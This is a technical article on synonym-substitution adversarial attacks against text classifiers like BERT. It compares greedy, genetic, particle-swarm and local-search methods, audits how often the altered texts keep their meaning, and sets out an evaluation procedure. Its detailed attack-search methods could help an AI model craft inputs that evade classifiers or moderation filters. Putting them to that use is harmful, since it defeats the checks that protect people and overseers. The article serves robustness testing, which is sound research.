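The search also chose "muted" over "boring", even though "boring" is the better synonym. "Muted" means "dull" when describing a sound or a colour. A search for the largest drop in probability tends to favour words like this, since a good synonym usually doesn't change the model's answer.

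The whole attack takes 20 queries: one for the original text, nine to hide each word, nine to test the candidates, and one for the text with both swaps. (The attacker already knows the result for "muted" alone.)

### How much the order matters

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with simpler attacks that used the same synonyms. One target was a convolutional network, a type of model that detects short, informative runs of words, and its accuracy on IMDB reviews was 86.6%. Swapping in random synonyms until the label changed or the words ran out reduced accuracy to 45.4%. Working from left to right and choosing the most damaging synonym for each word reduced it to 10.0%. PWWS, which also chooses the order in which to replace words, reduced it to 5.5%. Random substitution therefore accounted for about half of the total drop, and choosing the most damaging synonyms accounted for most of the rest,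 while the order made little difference.

PWWS's word order did, however, greatly reduce the number of replacements. PWWS replaced only 3.8% of the words, while the left-to-right attack replaced 15.1%. The difference was much smaller against an LSTM that reads the text in both directions (a BiLSTM), where PWWS replaced 3.4% and the left-to-right attack 4.3%.

An experiment by Jin and colleagues seems to contradict this. On MR, a set of film reviews that average 20 words, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When they picked the words at random instead of by importance, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. But that comparison held the share of changed words constant, while the left-to-right attack could keep replacing words until it worked. The order of replacement matters a great deal when an attacker may change only a few words, but much less without that limit.

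Classifiers with more labels are harder to attack. On news stories with four possible topics, PWWS replaced 16.8% of the words, but the convolutional network's accuracy was still 56.7%, down from 90.6%.

Greedy attacks need few queries because the number grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for the 20-word reviews, 1,134 for IMDB reviews of 215 words, and 4,403 for news articles of 885 words, or about five to eight queries per word.

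### Genetic search

In a greedy search, an early swap that looked good may rule out a better combination. The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues works on many altered versions of the text at once, so one bad choice matters less.

Its basic step picks a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours in the embeddings, and replaces it with whichever of its candidates most raises the probability of the wrong label. The attack applies this step 60 times to the original text to get the first generation of 60 texts. It then repeats the following for up to 20 generations:

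- If the best text in the population fools the model, stop. Otherwise copy it unchanged into the next generation.
- Fill the other 59 places with children. Each child has two parents, drawn at random with a chance in proportion to their scores, and takes each word from one parent or the other with equal probability.
- Apply the basic step once to each child.

Suppose one parent is "It was a muted film with a weak plot" and the other is "It was a dull picture with a weak plot". Their child has a one in four chance of getting both swaps, and the same chance of getting neither. Crossing texts this way lets the attack combine swaps it found separately.

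Alzantot and colleagues also tried the basic step by itself, applying it greedily to a single text. This greedy version fooled their LSTM on 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words, while the full attack fooled it on 97% and changed 14.7%. For inference, the hypotheses average nine words, and the attack could change at most a quarter of them. Within that limit, the full attack succeeded on 70% of the examples and the greedy version on none.

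The basic step tests up to four candidates, so a generation can take up to about 240 queries and a complete run nearly 5,000. On one graphics processor, a successful attack took an average of 43.5 seconds for a review and 5 seconds for an inference pair.

### Particle swarm search

Particle swarm optimisation dates from 1995 and was inspired by flocks of birds and schools of fish. Many particles move through a search space at once, each drawn both to the best place it has found and to the best place any of them has found. Zang, Yang and colleagues (2019) adapted the method to text in *Textual Adversarial Attack as Combinatorial Optimization*, an early draft of the paper on sememe attacks.

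Here each particle is a complete altered text, with a velocity V between −3 and 3 at each word position. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ⱽ) converts V to the probability, between 4.7% and 95.3%, that the particle adopts the word a best text has in that position. The attack starts by making 60 copies of the original, changing one word in each and setting the velocities at random. If no particle fools the model, the attack updates the velocities, moves the particles and tries again, for up to 20 rounds. In each round it also changes one more word in some particles to keep the swarm varied. Particles that already differ a lot from the original are less likely to get this change.

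The draft prints the update for each position, apart from some misplaced brackets and subscripts, as

V ← ωV + (1 − ω) × [e(own best, current) + e(swarm best, current)],

where e is 1 if the two texts have the same word in that position and −1 if they differ. The inertia ω falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search.

Suppose a particle has "dull" where both best texts have "muted", its velocity there is 0.2, and ω is 0.8. The new velocity is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.24, which gives a 44% chance of adopting "muted". If the particle already had "muted", the new velocity would be 0.16 + 0.4 = 0.56, which gives a 64% chance of a move that changes nothing. The formula as printed therefore makes a particle less likely to move where its word differs from the one in the best texts than where it matches.

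The sign in the printed formula is almost certainly wrong. In the standard swarm formula, a larger gap between a particle and the best position pulls the particle harder towards that position. According to the draft, low inertia late in the search should also gather the particles around the best texts, but with ω at 0.2 the printed formula would cut the chance of adopting "muted" to 17%. With the sign reversed, a word that differs from both best texts has a velocity of 0.56 and a 64% chance of moving early in the search, rising to an 84% chance at the end.

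TextAttack's reimplementation reverses the sign. Its function returns −3 for matching words and 3 for differing ones, and with that larger scale the same formula would give "dull" a velocity of 1.36 and an 80% chance of moving. This supports the correction but doesn't settle the matter, because a GitHub user pointed out that the code passes the two texts to the moving function in the reverse of the order it expects, so it starts from the best text and copies in words from the current one. If so, 80% would be the chance of keeping "dull", and the two reversals would cancel out. Anyone who reruns the attack should check the order in their own copy.

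A swarm that moves the wrong way can still succeed, because the extra changes are also a way of searching. In TextAttack, each of these changes begins by testing every candidate in every position. The code finds the best replacement for each word, then picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to how much it raises the score. This is close to a greedy step. Because of the testing, a run can take far more than 1,200 queries, the product of 60 particles and 20 rounds.

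Unlike the published attack, TextAttack's ready-made version also counts any wrong label as a success and has no limit on the share of words it may change, so its success rates aren't directly comparable with the published ones.

*LEAP* (2023), a later variant, sets the swarm's starting velocities partly with Lévy flights, which are random walks made up mostly of short steps with an occasional very long one. This is meant to spread the particles more widely. In TextAttack's version of the method, the probabilities of moving add up to 1 across the sentence, so a particle adopts about one new word per move. Each extra change is the best single swap available.

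### Local search and the cost in queries

The local search by Liu and colleagues keeps only one text but can undo earlier replacements. At each step it considers every way to replace one more word, restore one original word, or swap one replacement for another. It makes the change that raises the score the most, and stops when the model gives a wrong answer or no change raises the score. If it could only replace more words, it would be an ordinary greedy search.

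For the review of the dull film, local search would test the nine candidates, choose "muted", test the six candidates for the other three words, and find "picture". This takes at most 16 queries, including the original text, compared with 20 for PWWS. But in longer texts, local search needs more queries than the greedy attacks because it retests all the remaining candidates after every swap.

Liu and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the score that local search reaches. If swaps have diminishing returns and at least one word has three or more candidates, the score is at least half of the best possible. However, hardly any of the texts they checked had diminishing returns, and the general version of the limit gets weaker the further a text is from having them. Even half of the best score may not be enough for the attack to succeed. If the best combination gives the wrong label a probability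 of 0.9, half of that is 0.45, so a two-label classifier would still give the right answer.

The experiments are more useful than the proof. Liu and colleagues kept the candidate substitutions from existing attacks and changed only the search method. They used texts of 10 to 100 words and counted an attack as failed if it changed more than 25% of the words. The table gives the success rate and average number of queries for some of these tests.

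| Attack and its candidates | Target and data | With its own search | With local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS, WordNet | BiLSTM, IMDB | 87.8%, 153 queries | 92.3%, 579 queries |
| TextFooler, embeddings | BERT, MR | 78.6%, 128 queries | 92.9%, 614 queries |
| TextFooler, embeddings | BERT, SNLI | 88.9%, 69 queries | 95.9%, 279 queries |
| Genetic, embeddings | LSTM, IMDB | 94.6%, 2,257 queries | 99.3%, 665 queries |
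| Swarm, sememes | BERT, SST-2 | 89.4%, 1,642 queries | 89.6%, 344 queries |
| Swarm, sememes | BERT, SNLI | 76.4%, 2,151 queries | 76.4%, 233 queries |
| Swarm, sememes | BERT, IMDB | 94.8%, 5,375 queries | 94.2%, 4,332 queries |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, since the rows differ in their candidates, texts and targets. Local search succeeded more often in 25 of Liu and colleagues' 26 tests, and the exception is in the last row. They say it used an order of magnitude fewer queries than genetic and swarm search in six cases out of eight, which overstates the reduction. By their own figures, the number of queries fell by a factor of nine or more in three cases, and by a factor of only 1.2 for BERT on IMDB.

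The second row matters most for testing a classifier. TextFooler failed on 21% of the reviews, and a report based on it might call the classifier robust on those. Local search with the same candidates failed on only 7%, so about two thirds of that apparent robustness came from TextFooler's weaker search. A sensible procedure is to run a greedy attack on every text, then local search on the texts it fails on.

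### The 2020 comparison of candidates and searches

The published version of the swarm paper, from 2020, tested every combination of three sources of candidates and three searches. Zang and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified inputs, each 10 to 100 words long, from each of three datasets (IMDB, SST-2 and SNLI) and attacked a BiLSTM and BERT, the standard classifiers of the time. They allowed at most 25% of the words to change. The swarm again used 60 particles and 20 rounds, and the greedy search was the one from PWWS. The version of BERT that Jin and colleagues attacked has 110 million parameters, about two thousand times fewer than the largest model that Kostić and colleagues tested in 2026, so the rates below don't describe current models.

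These are the success rates against BERT on SST-2:

| Candidates | Greedy | Genetic | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings with a language model | 56.2% | 66.2% | 74.4% |
| WordNet | 64.6% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| HowNet sememes | 74.8% | (unreliable) | 91.2% |

The paper includes a row for sememes with genetic search, but all six of its figures are identical to those for embeddings with swarm search, probably because of a copying error. In the draft's earlier test on a BiLSTM, sememe substitution succeeded on 92.6% of inputs with genetic search and 94.6% with swarm search, so the swarm's advantage may be small when there are plenty of candidates. With WordNet synonyms, the figures were 73.8% and 82.5%.

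Sememes with the swarm beat WordNet with greedy search by 26.6 percentage points. Switching from WordNet to sememes added 10.2 points under greedy search and 10.3 under the swarm. Switching from greedy search to the swarm added 16.3 points with WordNet and 16.4 with sememes. The two effects are almost independent here, and changing the search method contributed more than changing the source of substitutes.

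That split doesn't hold generally. Against the BiLSTM on the same dataset, sememes added about 14 points and the swarm only 6. Against BERT on SNLI, sememes added between 14 and 16 points and the swarm between 10 and 13. Inference hypotheses are short, so the attacker can change only two or three words. With so few combinations to search, having more options for each word probably matters more than a better search method.

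Both gains need qualifying, because sememes offered over three times as many candidates per word as WordNet, and the swarm made many more queries than a greedy search does. The later result for local search, 89.6% with 344 queries, suggests that a good search needs only a fraction of the swarm's queries. Some successes were also invalid, since people who read a sample of the texts that fooled BERT judged the original label still correct for 72% of those from the sememe attack.

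Success rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Alzantot and colleagues reported 70% for their genetic attack on natural language inference. Zang and colleagues got 44% with the same kind of attack on two other models. Liu and colleagues got 34% on a simple neural network, but they attacked every correctly classified test item of suitable length instead of a sample.

### Do the altered texts fool other models?

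An attacker who can't query a model thousands of times might attack a similar model locally and send only the resulting texts to the target. This works if the examples transfer, meaning that a text that fools one model also fools another.

Zang and colleagues tested this by giving BERT the texts that had fooled the BiLSTM, and vice versa. The table shows the receiving model's accuracy on the texts from the sememe and swarm attack, so lower figures mean better transfer.

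| Direction | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM to BERT | 75.8% | 64.7% | 59.5% |
| BERT to BiLSTM | 78.4% | 58.1% | 46.9% |

Most of the texts that fooled one model on film reviews did not fool the other. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell from about 90% on ordinary sentences to 64.7% on texts from the sememe attack, but an attacker who relied on transfer would still fail about two times out of three. Texts from PWWS transferred almost as well on SST-2, where BERT's accuracy was 64.9%, and slightly better from BERT to BiLSTM on SNLI.

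TextFooler's examples show the same difference between tasks. In Jin and colleagues' tests, BERT correctly labelled 87.9% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled an LSTM, but only 59.3% of the SNLI pairs that had fooled ESIM, a model designed for inference. Their figures don't support their claim that examples made against BERT, their most accurate target, transfer better than others. The convolutional network correctly labelled 84.1% of the reviews aimed at BERT, but only 74.9% of those aimed at the LSTM.

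The better transfer for inference may come partly from swaps, such as "pie" to "ham", that can change the correct answer. Two models that both change their answers after such a swap will seem to share a weakness, even though both may be right.

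## Checking that the altered text still means the same

A success rate counts every altered text that the model gets wrong, including texts whose correct answer has changed. Jin and colleagues wrote that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label people would choose. Later studies asked readers more specific questions and mostly got less favourable answers.

Most attacks run automatic checks during the search, such as comparing the original word with its substitute, comparing the original text with the altered text, or running a grammar checker. Each of these checks misses many bad substitutions, so someone still has to read a sample of the results.

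### How many swaps are really synonyms

Chiang and Lee checked 4,140 news items from AG-News, a collection sorted into four topics, that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. They used a program to guess each original word's sense in its sentence, then looked up whether the replacement was a WordNet synonym for that sense. Of 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms for the sense in use, and 75.4% were synonyms for another sense of the word. Nearly all the rest were other forms of the same word.

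In one item, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood now analysed his "lineage". In another, "A company" became "amp company", because "A" is also the symbol for the ampere. (An appendix gives 16.2% and 73.2% for the same 26,600 replacements, without explaining the difference. Either way, no more than about one swap in five used the right sense.)

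They also took words that TextFooler had replaced and collected 30 candidates for each from embeddings and from BERT. The table shows how many of the 30, on average, were of each kind.

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
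| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

These figures depend on WordNet, which is a strict standard. It has no synonyms for "pie", so even "tart" would go in the last column. Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to judge the words in that column, which holds over 90% of the candidates. The program that guesses each word's sense also makes mistakes, and some WordNet senses are so close that a synonym from the wrong sense still fits.

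WordNet can also be too permissive. It lists "commend" as a synonym for "recommend", but hardly anyone would write "I highly commend it" in a film review.

An attack can still be valid when a substitute matches the wrong sense of the original word. For example, the story about the politician is on the same topic whether the scientist analyses his blood or his lineage. The audit shows that most of these swaps aren't what people ordinarily call synonym substitutions, but it doesn't show how many of them change the correct answer.

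### Word similarity

The usual check on a single swap is a minimum cosine similarity between the two words in counter-fitted embeddings. Chiang and Lee measured how well this cut-off separates synonyms of the right sense from other replacements. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing.

The cut-off did very well against antonyms (0.980) and well against random words (0.900 for common, 0.919 for rare). It scored only 0.627 against synonyms of the wrong sense, so it can't reliably reject "urge" while keeping "commend".

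The score against other forms of the same word was 0.433, worse than guessing. "Voted" is closer to "vote" than most real synonyms are, so a stricter cut-off tends to remove synonyms and leave words with changed endings. In one headline, a strict version of TextFooler changed "Chavez Recall Vote" to "Chavez Recall Voted".

### Sentence similarity

Comparing whole sentences mostly fails to catch words used in the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per text, using one kind of replacement at a time, and measured the similarity with the widely used Universal Sentence Encoder. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did, whether or not the synonyms had the right sense. Even when random common words were swapped in, the similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, and attacks often set their minimum acceptable similarity at around 0.85 or lower.

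Two texts that share most of their words get similar vectors, whatever the remaining words mean. Chiang and Lee tried four other encoders. Two were better at telling antonyms from synonyms, but the largest of the four was not.

BAE checks each new version of the text against the previous one instead of the original, so small changes can add up to a large change in meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) found the same flaw in the TextFooler code they used for *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. When they compared every version with the original and kept the same cut-offs, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 25% on AG-News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

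A strict sentence-similarity check blocks many attacks, but the swaps that pass may be no better than those that pass a looser one. Of the four attacks that Hauser and colleagues studied, BAE requires the highest sentence similarity (0.936), yet people rated its swaps lowest.

### Grammar checking

Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool, a free grammar checker based mainly on handwritten rules, on texts altered by TextFooler and by the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of the TextFooler texts and 32% of the genetic attack texts. Some were errors that people rarely make, as in "a grates, lanky flick". Across 3,115 texts, cases of "a" before a plural rose from 20 to 294.

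LanguageTool is much weaker at detecting verb errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then found 0.97 errors per item and did not flag "IBM to hires even more new workers". An attack that uses the tool as a filter will keep errors of this kind, which is how "Recall Voted" passed the filter.

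Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about the output of nine attacks. The participants thought the attacks had added grammar errors to 40.6% of the texts, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in 17.7%.

The same study reports that people suspected tampering less often in texts with grammar errors (44.6%) than in texts without them (73.0%). This may be a coding mistake. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors. If someone counted "yes" as reporting an error, the two figures would be swapped, and people would have suspected tampering more often in texts with grammar errors, as one would expect.

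Correct grammar is not evidence that the meaning is unchanged. TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", which is grammatical but much more favorable to the film.

### Asking people

Researchers have mainly asked people what the correct label for an altered text is and whether its meaning has stayed the same. These two questions can produce very different results.

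Zang and colleagues checked whether altered sentences kept their original label. For each attack and target model, they took 200 altered sentences from SST-2 and had three workers mark each one positive or negative. The table shows how often the majority vote matched the original label.

| Text | Aimed at BERT | Aimed at BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Sememes with swarm search | 72.0% | 70.5% |
| WordNet with greedy search | 66.5% | 72.0% |
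| Embeddings with genetic search | 74.5% | 65.5% |
| Embeddings with genetic search, looser limits | 56.5% | 59.5% |

Agreement was 90.0% on untouched sentences and significantly lower for every attack, but the differences between the first three rows are not significant. With 200 sentences, each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so these results can't show whether sememes or WordNet synonyms preserve the label better.

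Dyrmishi and colleagues got similar overall results on three sets of reviews. Their participants chose the right label for 88.8% of original texts and 71.9% of altered ones. The share was 85.9% for TextFooler, 74.8% for PWWS, 63.5% for the sememe attack, and 55.4% for BAE and CLARE, which is little better than chance. PWWS, which uses WordNet, did better here than the sememe attack, the reverse of the result for BERT above. They used TextAttack's version of the sememe attack, which doesn't limit the share of words changed, but this may not explain the reversal, since they found no link between that share and label agreement.

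Answers to questions about meaning depend more on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. So they asked people to rate their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

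Hauser and colleagues showed workers a short passage with the changed word highlighted. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 3.47 for TextFooler, 2.70 for PWWS, 2.55 for BERT-Attack and 1.85 for BAE. When workers saw only the pair of words, without the passage, PWWS scored 3.83. Its lower score in context fits the audit by Chiang and Lee, since a synonym for the wrong sense of a word can look fine outside the sentence.

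Human judgments of meaning also need checking. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the sentence. The researchers rewrote the instructions and added test pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch".

Automatic scores still mislead attackers. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that did well on such scores, but human judges decided that 7% of its altered texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The attack took replacements from a masked language model and deleted words, which probably accounts for some of the nonsense.

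### Correcting the success rate

Multiplying an attack's success rate by its label agreement estimates how often it succeeds with a valid text. For Zang and colleagues' sememe attack on BERT, the success rate on SST-2 is 91.2% and the agreement is 72.0%, which gives an estimate of 66%.

This slightly understates the attack's success, because people disagreed with the label on 10% of unaltered sentences. Correcting for this by dividing 72.0% by 90.0% gives a validity of 80%, and 80% of 91.2% is 73%.

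That correction makes an assumption of its own, which is that people never give the original label to a text that no longer deserves it. If a text has turned into nonsense and people guess, they will pick the original label half the time. Let a be the agreement on altered texts and g the chance that an invalid text still gets its original label. Then

validity = (a − g) / (0.90 − g).

With g = 0, this is the simple division above. With g = 0.5, validity is 0.22 / 0.40, or 55%, and the valid success rate falls to 50%. The true figures probably lie between these two cases, since some invalid texts clearly reverse the opinion and others are just unclear.

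| | Sememes with swarm search | WordNet with greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Reported success | 91.2% | 64.6% |
| Agreement with the original label | 72.0% | 66.5% |
| Success × agreement | 66% | 43% |
| Corrected, if people never pick the original label for invalid texts | 73% | 48% |
| Corrected, if people guess on invalid texts | 50% | 27% |

The sememe attack stays well ahead on every line, mainly because it succeeds more often. The uncertainty about which attack is more valid therefore hardly affects the ranking.

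Even the corrected figures may understate how vulnerable BERT was, because a search that stopped at an invalid text may have left a valid one untried.

### What stricter checks leave

To find out what would happen if the automatic checks matched human judgement, Morris and colleagues had people rate pairs of words and texts at different levels of similarity. They set the minimum similarity at the level where people on average agreed that the meaning was the same, which was 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They then added both minimums and LanguageTool to TextFooler and attacked BERT again.

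| Data | Original TextFooler | Stricter checks | Without the word check | Without the sentence check | Without the grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |

The word check accounted for most of the effect, and the grammar check had almost none. Across the three sets of reviews, average ratings for preserved meaning rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18. The altered texts also became harder to spot. Judges correctly told real MR reviews from altered ones 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%.

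Hauser and colleagues tightened the similarity limits in stages. With minimum similarities of 0.7 for words and 0.85 for sentences, TextFooler succeeded on 23% of AG-News items and 43% of Yelp reviews. With minimums of 0.8 and 0.90, it succeeded on 8% and 11%. The success rate never levels off as the limits tighten, so it means little unless the limits are reported with it.

Strict limits reject good swaps along with bad ones. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attacks on MR reviews. In one, the original TextFooler changed "passable date film" to "presentable date film", and BERT's prediction changed from negative with 99.1% confidence to positive with 86.6% confidence. The two words mean nearly the same here, so this looks like a real error by BERT, but the stricter version of TextFooler rejected the swap. The stricter version allowed "clever bits" to become "clever traits",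 a worse swap, in a review that BERT had originally classified with only 60.8% confidence.

### Is the weakness an artefact?

Hauser and colleagues conclude that these attacks succeed mainly by feeding the model poor data, and that between 96% and 99% of the successes don't preserve meaning. The estimate starts from single swaps. People on average at least "somewhat agreed" that the meaning was preserved for 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. If q is that share and p(i) is the proportion of successful attacks that change i words, the proportion in which every swap is acceptable is about

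p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

A text altered by TextFooler has a 24% chance of passing with one swap, 5.8% with two, and 1.4% with three. Most successful attacks change several words, so the overall pass rate is around 4%.

The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes. But the estimate could also be too low, because more texts would pass if good swaps tend to occur together, for instance in texts full of words with close synonyms. In the extreme case where the swaps in a text are either all good or all bad, the figure for TextFooler would be 24%.

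A bigger objection is that Hauser and colleagues require every swap to preserve the meaning, whereas an altered text is valid as long as its original label is still correct. A film review can contain several clumsy words and still make clear whether the reviewer liked the film. By that test, TextFooler did rather well in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, where 85.9% of its texts kept their label.

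There is little support for the claim that BERT collapses when a text is reworded with true synonyms. Most of the swaps were not true synonyms, and the attack success rate falls to around a tenth under strict checks. Poor wording explains much of the headline success rate, but the valid successes that remain in Zang and colleagues' sample give good support to the claim that BERT often misjudges reviews that people still read correctly.

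### What a large model can judge

Reading thousands of altered texts is slow and expensive, so recent tests often use a large language model instead. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave ChatGPT and three English teachers the same 100 pairs of news titles for each attack and had them rate how well the meaning was preserved, from 1 to 5. The teachers' averages were 1.88 for TextFooler, 1.85 for PWWS and 3.02 for BAE. ChatGPT's were 2.06, 2.49 and 3.71. ChatGPT also rated BAE highest, but it gave every attack a higher average than the teachers did, so its scores would have made all three look more valid than they were.

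(BAE came last when Hauser and colleagues asked about single swaps. It probably changes few words per title, so the title as a whole survives better.)

Newer model judges agree with a person about as well as a second person does. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged whether 150 altered texts kept their meaning. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.680 between the model and one person, 0.639 between the model and the other, and 0.634 between the two people. Today's best models are much stronger than this one and may do better.

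Raw agreement between a model judge and human annotators can be misleading. In *Brittlebench* (2026), they agreed 94.0% of the time, but the judge found only five failures in 2,400 altered examples. With so few failures, a judge that approved everything would score about as well. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) offers a better test by giving the judge some texts rewritten so that the verdict should change and others rewritten so that it should stay the same. For substitution attacks, the first group could include texts with "recommend" changed to "urge" and "hardly" changed to "just".

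A model judge can replace the sentence-similarity check and most of the routine human reading. People still need to label a sample, because the judge can't establish its own error rate. It may also make the same mistakes as the target model, especially if the two are closely related, and it may approve an altered technical term that no longer refers to anything.

### A checking procedure

For a test of a classifier or a question-answering model, these steps cover the main ways in which the checks above fail:

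1. Before the attack, decide what has to stay the same. For sentiment it may be only the label, but for factual questions it is nearly everything, so protect names, numbers and technical terms from replacement.
2. During the search, use a word-similarity limit to remove antonyms and unrelated words, and always compare the altered text with the original. Treat a grammar checker as a filter for obvious errors only.
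3. Give every success to a large model that is neither the target nor the source of the replacements. *perturber* (2026) separates the rewriting model from the judge in this way, and also measures how much of the text changed, since a judge will naturally approve texts that are almost identical. Mark the changed words and ask whether the original answer is still correct.
4. If the judge rejects a text, resume the search, because a valid text may still fool the model.
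5. Have three people label a random sample of the approved texts, mixed with untouched ones, without seeing the originals or the expected answers. A sample of 200 gives a margin of about six points. Have them label some rejected texts too, to find out how many valid ones the judge throws away.
6. Publish the raw success rate, the agreement on altered and untouched texts, the corrected rate and all the similarity limits, together with a few altered texts picked at random.

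## Finding which statistical regularities the attack exploits

When BERT misclassifies an altered review that people still read correctly, something other than the reviewer's opinion must have influenced its answer. The likely cause is usually a surface cue, a word or phrase that is correlated with a label in the training data but doesn't determine it. For instance, "amazing" is common in positive film reviews, but "It's amazing that anyone finished watching this" is a criticism.

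### How a word comes to count towards a label

The simplest text classifier gives every word a weight and adds up the weights. If the training data contains as many positive reviews as negative ones, a natural choice of weight is the word's log-odds:

ln(count in positive reviews / count in negative reviews).

A word that is three times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones scores ln 3, or about 1.1. A word three times as common in negative reviews scores −1.1, and a word equally common in both scores 0.

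Suppose that "dull" occurs 100 times in positive reviews and 300 times in negative ones, while "muted" occurs three times in positive reviews and once in a negative one. Replacing "dull" with "muted" then raises the log-odds of a positive label by 2.2, and half of that increase is based on only four occurrences of "muted". A review that the classifier had given an 85% probability of being negative now gets a 61% probability of being positive.

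BERT and its relatives don't have a list of weights like this, but they do learn associations between single words and labels. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) measured these associations for inference. They ranked the words in the SNLI training data by how strongly each goes with one label, then gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT trained on SNLI. The 50 words most strongly associated with "contradicts" raised the model's probability for that label by 12.5 percentage points more than the 50 most weakly associated ones. The difference was 14.7 points for "follows" and 7.9 for "neither".

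Some of these words look harmless, such as "there" and "near", associated with the label "follows", and "for" and "to", associated with "neither". Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a one-word input is very unnatural, so the effect in a full sentence may differ. The effect was also only 2.2 points for RoBERTa trained on a dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI.

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language task every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because a competent reader wouldn't judge a text by one word. They accept, though, that the word "amazing" is useful to a system that sorts film reviews. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) write in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that ordinary training often produces classifiers that rely on spurious cues.

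Collecting more data doesn't remove a cue. Suppose that "amazing" would be equally common in positive and negative examples, but the people writing them discard a fraction r of the negative ones that contain it and start again. Gardner and colleagues show that a fraction 1/(2 − r) of the remaining examples with "amazing" are then positive. If r is one half, two thirds of them are positive, however many examples people write.

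### Rare words and the choice among candidates

"Dull" and "muted" have log-odds of the same size, but the estimate for "muted" is much less reliable. One more negative review containing "muted" would cut its log-odds from 1.1 to 0.4, while one more containing "dull" would make almost no difference. The standard error of log-odds calculated from counts a and b is roughly √(1/a + 1/b). This is 1.15 for "muted", with counts of 3 and 1, and 0.12 for "dull", with counts of 300 and 100. With so few occurrences, "muted" could really be three times as common in negative reviews, or nearly 30 times as common in positive ones.

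Gardner and colleagues use a test that takes this into account. With two balanced labels, a word that occurs n times, a proportion p of them under one label, scores

z = (p − 0.5) / (0.5/√n).

Both words have a p of 0.75, but "muted" scores 1 and "dull" scores 10. In SNLI's vocabulary of 28,000 words, many words will score 1 or 2 by chance, so a word needs a score of about 5 to count as a cue. Training a classifier involves no such test, so the classifier may still give "muted" a substantial weight.

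An attacker can exploit these accidental weights without knowing about them. As an illustration, assume that every candidate is a perfect synonym and deserves the same weight as the original word, but that the classifier's learned weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centered on that value. On average, a candidate picked blindly does not change the total. An attacker who tries several candidates and keeps the most damaging one shifts the total by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with 3 candidates and 1.59 with 11.

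| Candidates per word | Expected extreme, in standard deviations | Shift per swap, rare candidates (error 1.15) | Shift per swap, common candidates (error 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 1.59 | 1.83 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.60 | 0.26 |

For SST-2, WordNet supplies an average of about 3 candidates per word and HowNet about 11, while TextFooler considers at most 50. Suppose the classifier gives a review's correct label a probability of 98%, which is a log-odds of about 4. If the candidates are rare words, the attacker would need five swaps to change the label with 3 candidates per word, but three with 11. If the candidates are common words, the attacker would need more than 20 swaps even with 11 per word.

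The model therefore predicts that larger candidate sets make an attack stronger even if the candidates are no better, with diminishing returns. Going from 3 to 11 candidates nearly doubles the predicted shift per swap, and going from 11 to 50 adds about 40%. The results from Zang and colleagues fit the prediction that larger sets help. With the same swarm search against a BiLSTM on SST-2, the attack succeeded on 79.2% of sentences with WordNet candidates and 93.8% with sememe candidates.

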